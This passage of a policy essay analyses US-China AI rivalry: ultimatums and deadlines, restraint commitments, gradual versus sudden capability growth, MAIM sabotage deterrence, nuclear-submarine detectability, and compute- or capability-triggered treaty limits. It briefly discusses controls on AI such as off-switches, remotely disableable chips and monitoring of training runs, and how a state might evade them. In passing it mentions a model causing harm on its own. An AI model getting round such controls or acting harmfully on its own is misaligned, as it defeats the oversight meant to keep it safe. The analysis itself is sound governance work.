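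Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not take major military actions by itself, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump announced "joint guardrails" the next day, but by 21 November KJZZ could find no details of what they were or when negotiations would begin. Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, in Romanian, reported that Trump had already told NBC that he and Xi had not gone into definitions. Neither government seems to have announced a separate session of the AI dialogue that month.

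By late November, the two countries had therefore planned a warning channel, reached an agreement in principle about military decisions and promised to do more. The channel could help if one side's AI caused an accident that looked like an attack. Keeping humans in charge of weapons could also make a sudden war less likely. Neither measure limits how powerful either country's AI becomes, so both do more to reduce the fear of an imminent attack than the fear of decline.

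No government seems to have publicly told a rival to stop an AI project by a given date. The closest equivalents are trade deadlines. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that China's suspension of its ban on exporting certain critical minerals to the United States would expire in late November, and the two countries' trade truce in January. China had also threatened countermeasures against new American chip controls, but these would be economic. The AI company Anthropic wrote in *2028* (2026) that there is "only a limited period of time" to set the conditions of the competition. This is a company's judgement about policy and carries no threat of force.

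A state that wanted to issue such an ultimatum would find it hard to specify how a rival could show it had complied. American planes could photograph Soviet missiles leaving Cuba, but aerial photographs wouldn't show whether a datacentre had switched from a forbidden training run to ordinary work. Even a rival that obeyed might therefore have trouble proving it before the deadline.

### Why a promise made beforehand is hard to believe

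A state that expects to gain a decisive advantage could try to reassure its rivals with restraint measures, which are steps it takes beforehand to limit how it can use the advantage. A promise alone would do little to reassure them. When a country breaks an ordinary treaty, other states can punish it by cutting trade or joining its enemies, but by definition they could do nothing effective against a state with a decisive advantage.

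Paying in advance wouldn't be enough either. If war cost B 0.1, as in the earlier examples, fighting today would be worth 0.4 to B. A can hand over this year's revenue, worth 0.05, but B would also have to be sure of getting about 37% of all later revenue. Tan proposes a similar solution to the race, in which the winner shares its gains with the loser. In the numerical example above, the loser would have to receive about 45% of the prize to close the gap Tan describes. Sharing that much would remove most of the reason to race, but only if the loser could count on getting its share after losing the power to demand it.

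The state could instead try to build the restraint into the technology, for example by training its AI to refuse to help overpower other countries. Hendrycks and colleagues mention joint off-switches, and Miles Brundage, in Kreps and colleagues, discusses chips that others could disable remotely if their owner broke the rules. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI might itself help states make binding commitments. All of these measures would have to hold when the state was most tempted to break them. A government with a superintelligence might retrain it, or use it to design chips without an off-switch.

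Rivals would also need to check that the measures were real. Hendrycks and colleagues propose AI inspectors that examine a datacentre's code on site and, to protect its secrets, report only whether it follows the rules. Brundage suggests accounting for how the large clusters are used, so that little computing power is left for hidden projects. Such checks can backfire, since inspectors might find that the other side was closer to success than anyone had thought, and knowledge of how a datacentre works could help a saboteur.

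Measures that keep the advantage from becoming decisive are probably more believable. Two states that both have advanced AI and enough chips to run it can still punish each other for breaking an agreement. A leading state would therefore have to let its rival keep up to some extent, which is the opposite of what export controls are meant to do. Many American officials would see this concession as giving away the race, and they could reasonably ask what would stop China from using the same technology to pull ahead.

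## What changes if AI capability grows continuously?

A state is most tempted to attack a rival's AI project when it can identify a moment after which an attack would come too late. If AI improves in many small steps, there may be no such moment. But three things can each change gradually or suddenly: how well AI systems do on tests, how much they affect the odds of winning a war, and what rival governments believe about both. A steady rise in test results can still produce a sudden military change. And a government that learns about its rival's progress only once a year will mistake steady progress for a series of jumps.

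### The same months on two measures

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Since then the best score on the index has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates the pace at about 15 points a year since April 2024 and about 8 before that. So the index shows one acceleration, followed by about two years of steady growth.

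ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI system can work out the rules and goal of unfamiliar, game-like environments. When the test came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. At the start of May, GPT-5.5 still scored only 0.43%, according to *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test. ARC Prize gave Claude Opus 5 about 30% in July. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

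| 2026 | Best ARC-AGI-3 score | Points gained on Epoch's index since March, at 14 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Late March | 0.5% | 0 |
| 1 May | 0.5% | 1 |
| 24 July | 30% | 5 |
| 3 September | 62.7% | 6 |

The ARC-AGI-3 score could jump even if the models improve gradually. Suppose a task takes 50 correct steps in a row. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes 0.5% of such tasks. At 95% it finishes 8%, and at 99% it finishes 61%. ARC Prize doesn't score its test this way, but scores tend to jump like this on any test that needs many things to go right at once.

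The index isn't perfectly smooth either. In Epoch's figures, OpenAI's o1 came three months after o1-mini and scored 6 points higher. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro set the next record three and a half months later, but by only 2 points, and its uncertainty range overlaps with o1's.

Whether growth looks steady also depends on the scale. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* takes the logarithm of this time horizon, which turns its growth into roughly a straight line. If the horizon doubles every four months, the line is straight, but the horizon grows from one hour to eight in a year, and to 64 the year after. An official worried about how long an AI could work alone at breaking into a network would care about the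 number of hours.

Scores also depend on the harness, the software around a model that controls what it remembers between moves. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the standard harness carries forward notes the model chooses to keep, while another preserves its reasoning and condenses long conversations. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the other on the same day in September. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a similar dispute over an earlier model that scored 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after each action.

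### Why small steps look safer

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps" and to arrive unevenly, so that neither the United States nor China leads in everything at once. Many gains would take years to matter, because people have to validate discoveries and factories have to make the goods.

If Mazarr is right, no single date stands out as the time to strike. On Epoch's trend, a rival gains about 1.2 points in a month, which is less than half the width of the uncertainty range around o1's score. Few governments would risk a war over that. But in the earlier power-shift example, dividing the shift into smaller steps did not keep the peace, because the declining state anticipated the eventual outcome. The long delays and uneven lead that Mazarr describes are more reassuring, since they would make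 the shift slower and smaller.

Gradual change also lets two governments bargain in instalments. Suppose that each quarter state A sells state B some advanced chips, and B lets A's inspectors into its datacentres. A state loses 0.02 by making its concession and gains 0.03 from its rival's, so each comes out 0.01 ahead every quarter. A state that takes its rival's concession and withholds its own gains an extra 0.02 once, but loses the later exchanges. If the arrangement has a 90% chance of surviving each quarter, those exchanges are worth 0.09, so cheating leaves the state worse off. If the two states exchanged everything at once, a state that cheated would have no later exchanges to lose.

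Instalments stop working when either side expects the arrangement to end soon. Once the arrangement's chance of surviving each quarter falls below two in three, the later exchanges are worth less than 0.02. A government that thinks its rival is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage may well put the chance lower than that. Instalments are therefore most useful while neither side expects a threshold.

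### Where would the red line be?

Gradual progress is a problem for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal for states to deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticised the proposal soon after it appeared, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, because they feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr's later essay repeats their objection that there is "no obvious threshold at which to launch an attack". Each side would study the other's progress with near-paranoid intensity and could easily misread it.

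Other critics agree. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, a nuclear attack. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, argues in *Refining MAIM* that deterrence requires a clearly communicated red line and that MAIM in its current form doesn't meet the conditions for stable deterrence.

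Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM does have a red line, which is AI research and development done entirely by AI systems. They also deny that deterrence needs an exact line, though they concede that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would not work. American generals, for example, have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have never said how destructive, yet no rival has taken down the US power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja expect regular talks to make the limits clearer. If talks fail, a rival would learn from early acts of sabotage that it had gone too far.

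The comparison with the power grid is weaker than it looks because taking down a grid is a deliberate act that a government can avoid, whereas an AI company could cross a line by doing slightly more of what it did last month. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and people still supervise the work. A foreign government would struggle to tell 26% from 40%, let alone explain why it would tolerate one and attack over the other.

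Fully autonomous AI research is a natural place to draw a line, but that line may come too late. David Abecassis of MIRI argues that such research could produce superintelligence in days or weeks, before a rival could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections say months or years, and that inspections could support an earlier line with a wider safety margin. But a government would have to choose a point for that earlier line along a gradual increase in capability, which is the difficulty the critics raised.

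Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would raise the risk of conflict. They argue that this is true of any race to superintelligence and that MAIM would make the race safer. Their argument is a fair defence of trying to manage the danger, but it doesn't provide a threshold for government action.

### Advancing by small steps

A fait accompli is a gain that one side takes, expecting the other to accept it rather than fight. A leading state could build one more cluster of chips or hand one more part of its research to AI. Each step would have an ordinary commercial explanation and look too small to justify sabotage.

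Suppose each step costs the rival 0.01, while sabotage would stop the leader for good but cost the rival 0.05. The rival won't respond if it thinks the leader will take only one step. If it thinks each step will lead to another with probability $r$, accepting them will cost it on average

$$\frac{0.01}{1-r}$$

which is more than 0.05 if $r$ is above 0.8. A rival that begins by putting $r$ at 0.5 will let the first few steps pass. But as the steps keep coming, it has reason to raise its estimate, and eventually it may attack over a step no bigger than the ones it accepted. The leader will find this hard to foresee, much as the language models in Payne's simulations were caught out when they relied on a rival's past restraint.

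Sabotage may also become harder with each step, because better AI could help the leader defend its networks. The rival would then have a reason to either attack early or give up on sabotage.

Mazarr would replace the threat of sabotage with formal mutual promises not to attack AI projects. He would also have the United States watch its rivals closely, avoid falling far behind, and disperse and harden its AI infrastructure. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making AI infrastructure more resilient. Hendrycks and his co-authors oppose such hardening, but gradual progress strengthens Mazarr's case, because a government that disperses its computing power a little at a time never gives its rival one obvious last chance to strike. However, a rival that relies on sabotage for its safety would still gradually lose that protection.

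A fixed deadline works poorly when AI capability grows continuously. Suppose a government told its rival to halt an AI project by 1 March. The rival's AI would be only about a point better on a capability index than it was on 1 February. Unlike Japan in 1941, the government would lose little by waiting another month. It could easily extend the deadline, which makes the deadline less dangerous but also less believable. The government could make it believable by tying the date to something that does expire, such as secret access to the rival's network, but that would restore the pressure to act that gradual progress had removed.

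### What if progress speeds up?

Gradual progress is reassuring only if rivals have time to respond to it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States stopped developing AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. At today's pace of 14 points a year on Epoch's index, a six-month lead amounts to 7 points, about the difference between o1-mini and o1. If AI took over the research and progress became ten times faster, the same six months would amount to 70 points, or five years of progress at today's pace, and that lead might be decisive even though capability had grown continuously.

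The speed-up itself could come quite suddenly. If AI did a share $a$ of the research in no time and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go

$$\frac{1}{1-a}$$

times as fast. A share of 26% would make it only 1.35 times as fast. A share of 80% would make it five times as fast, and a share of 90% ten times. So if AI's share grew by the same amount every month, little would change for a long time and then a great deal would. The real effect would be smaller, because experiments need computing time as well as labour. Anthropic's 26% is also not a measure of $a$, since Claude can lead a piece of work and still wait for people.

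Epoch's index showed no sustained doubling of the pace up to September 2026. On 5 November METR published an assessment, summarised on the website Globaia, of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. METR saw no clear bottleneck over the next 12 months in algorithms, computing power or data, and called the risk of even faster acceleration significant. Its estimate is subjective and covers one company, and METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times during the work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. The evidence therefore doesn't show that research has accelerated beyond its usual pace, but outsiders might not find out promptly if it did.

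### Progress that rivals cannot see

METR's figure for the trend at Anthropic was higher than the one Anthropic published with its Haiku 5.5 model, mainly because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. A government that watched only released models would underestimate such a company's AI capability until the company released its newer models, when months of progress would appear at once.

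In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) worry that mutual threats of sabotage are stable only while states can see into each other's projects. Security would have to keep advanced models away from terrorists while still letting rival governments spy on the work and disrupt it. Barnett and Scher think visibility is probably high now, because training a leading model takes many thousands of chips, but that this could change.

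A slow approach to AGI might be more dangerous than a fast one. Sarah Kreps, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that the main danger is a long period before AGI when states are unsure what their rivals can do. She thinks a faster and more transparent race could be safer. Miles Brundage replies in effect that speed is the danger, because companies and countries in a fast race are tempted to cut corners on safety. Kreps's case seems to depend more on transparency than on speed, but a government in a fast race would have more reason to keep secrets.

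Even good intelligence about a rival may not settle who is ahead. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI, unlike planes and missiles, isn't easy to count, and that tests of its abilities are often inaccurate. Two governments could look at the same systems and each conclude that it would win a war. One of them might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its networks.

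The evidence conflicts on what governments now believe. Mazarr finds that neither American nor Chinese officials seem to expect a sudden strategic defeat, and that Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as building the best model. But RAND's paper on the AI race reports that American national security circles picture a sprint to a finish line that one side will reach within a few years. Both could be true of the United States. Officials who believe in a finish line may stay calm as long as they expect to reach it first, but they might become alarmed if China took the lead.

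Beliefs can also change faster than the technology. Mazarr expects a series of alarming incidents, such as a model causing harm on its own or a terrorist using AI to invent a pathogen. A government might learn from one such incident about a capability that had existed for months.

### Could steady progress cross a military threshold?

Mazarr accepts that a single, profound threshold in AI capability would change his conclusions. The most worrying such threshold is the ability to find a rival's nuclear forces. Experts convened by RAND warned that better AI analysis, combined with more data from sensors and open sources, could convince countries that their nuclear forces were increasingly vulnerable (Defense One, *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War*, 2018).

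Suppose a state has ten missile submarines at sea, and its rival has the same chance of finding each one, independently of the others.

| Chance of finding each submarine | Chance of finding all ten |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

Better tracking makes almost no difference at first and a large difference near the end, as in the task with 50 steps. A government could watch its rival's sensors improve at a constant rate for years and still face a rapid military change.

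The two states would place the threshold at different levels of capability. The owner of the ten submarines might be alarmed once its rival could find each one with a probability of about 0.8, which gives a one-in-ten chance of losing them all. An attacker that wanted to be 99% sure of finding all ten would need a probability of 0.999 for each. Fearon doubts that any state could be so sure. There could therefore be a long period in which one state feared an attack that its rival could not safely make.

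Rendall and colleagues warn that such a fear might make states quick to use their weapons in a crisis, and that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that were falling behind. A steady trend would at least give the threatened state some time to respond, for example by putting more submarines to sea. If a rival had a 90% chance of finding each submarine, its chance of finding them all would be 35% with ten at sea and 12% with twenty. But submarines take years to build, and tracking software might improve faster.

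### Limits triggered by capability or computing

Some proposals tie limits to what AI can do or to how much computing developers use, because no calendar date suits gradual progress. An opinion article in the South China Morning Post calls for a conditional AI safety treaty between the United States and China. The treaty would restrict development only when models came too close to being able to cause global threats. A network of national AI safety institutes, including China's, would judge whether a model was safe, and governments could enforce the institutes' decisions by controlling access to computing power. According to the article, this solves the timing problem because nobody has to predict when AGI will arrive.

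MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, would apply limits at once. Developers could not train a model with more than $10^{24}$ floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs), which is less than leading models already use. Training runs above $10^{22}$ operations would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about half a million dollars in 2025, outside monitored facilities. The agreement would last until AI was no longer catastrophically dangerous.

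A fixed computing limit becomes looser every year, because developers find ways to reach the same capability with less computing. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimates that the computing required falls by about a factor of six each year. To keep capability constant, governments would have to cut the $10^{24}$ limit at the same rate, and it would reach $10^{22}$ in about two and a half years. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives much higher estimates, including a factor of 44 in one version of its analysis. At that rate, the limit would have to fall to $10^{22}$ in about 15 months.

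For this reason, Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that makes training more efficient. They think governments could check compliance because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Those checks would still be harder than counting chips, since inspectors can't see what a researcher is thinking about. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist.

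A capability trigger avoids this drift, but whether a model crosses it depends on the test and how it is run. If a treaty had set its limit at 80% on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra would have been below it with one harness and above it with another. The trigger would also have given little warning, because the best score rose from under 1% in May to over 60% in September. A broad index such as Epoch's rises more predictably, but nobody knows which score on it corresponds to a military danger. Governments may have to choose between such an index and a test of a particular danger, whose result could jump from safe to unsafe between one model and the next.

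Some critics reject limits of either kind. The National Institute for Public Policy, a US think tank, argues that AI is a general-purpose capability and can't be counted and capped like a class of weapons. It adds that slowing everyone down would help China, which is behind in several areas. MIRI's proposal partly addresses the first objection because it counts chips instead of AI systems. The second is harder to answer because a limit that stops both countries at the same level takes away the leader's advantage. The leader would need a strong reason to agree to it, such as fear of losing control of AI.

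Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think that inspections thorough enough for ordinary arms control would expose too many military and economic secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for instance by running it on distinct hardware. That could help with weapons, but it would do less about a system that designs better AI, which has no military purpose until someone gives it one.

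### Can a trigger become a date to race or strike before?

Suppose a treaty will freeze development once any model scores 21 points above today's best on Epoch's index. If scores rise 14 points a year, both governments can work out that the freeze is 18 months away. The follower has that long to catch up before its position becomes permanent. If it doesn't expect to catch up, it has a reason to sabotage the leader before the freeze. The leader has the same period to turn its advantage into weapons that the treaty doesn't cover.

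The trigger does have the advantage of adjusting to the pace of progress, unlike a calendar deadline. If progress became twice as fast, the freeze would come after nine months, while a date set 18 months ahead would allow twice as much progress as intended. But because the freeze has no fixed date, the two governments may disagree about how much time is left, and the one that expects the trigger sooner will feel more pressure to act.

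MIRI's limits would apply from the start, so states would have no future trigger to race towards, though they might race while negotiating the agreement. The danger would be greater if a state broke the agreement. A state that expelled inspectors from datacentres with 100,000 advanced chips, each doing $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, could finish a training run of $10^{26}$ operations, a hundred times the limit, in about 29 days. The draft agreement starts enforcement with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans, which would probably take longer than that to work. Other states would then have a deadline of about a month to disrupt the run, and a state planning to cheat would have a reason to prepare its defences first.

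Governments could make that month longer by limiting how many chips any country keeps in one place, or by fitting chips with tamper-resistant controls that work without inspectors present. Barnett and Scher want states to build in advance the means to monitor and halt AI development, an "Off Switch" they could use whenever they agreed it was necessary. This would save months of negotiation in a crisis, but the states would still have to agree to use it, and the leading state might refuse.

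Several small triggers would be less dangerous than one large one. A treaty could bring in extra inspectors at one capability level, require approval for large training runs at the next, and stop them only at the last. Neither side would gain much by racing or striking just before a new inspection. But a state could break such rules a little at a time, and its rivals would again have to decide which small violation was worth a confrontation.
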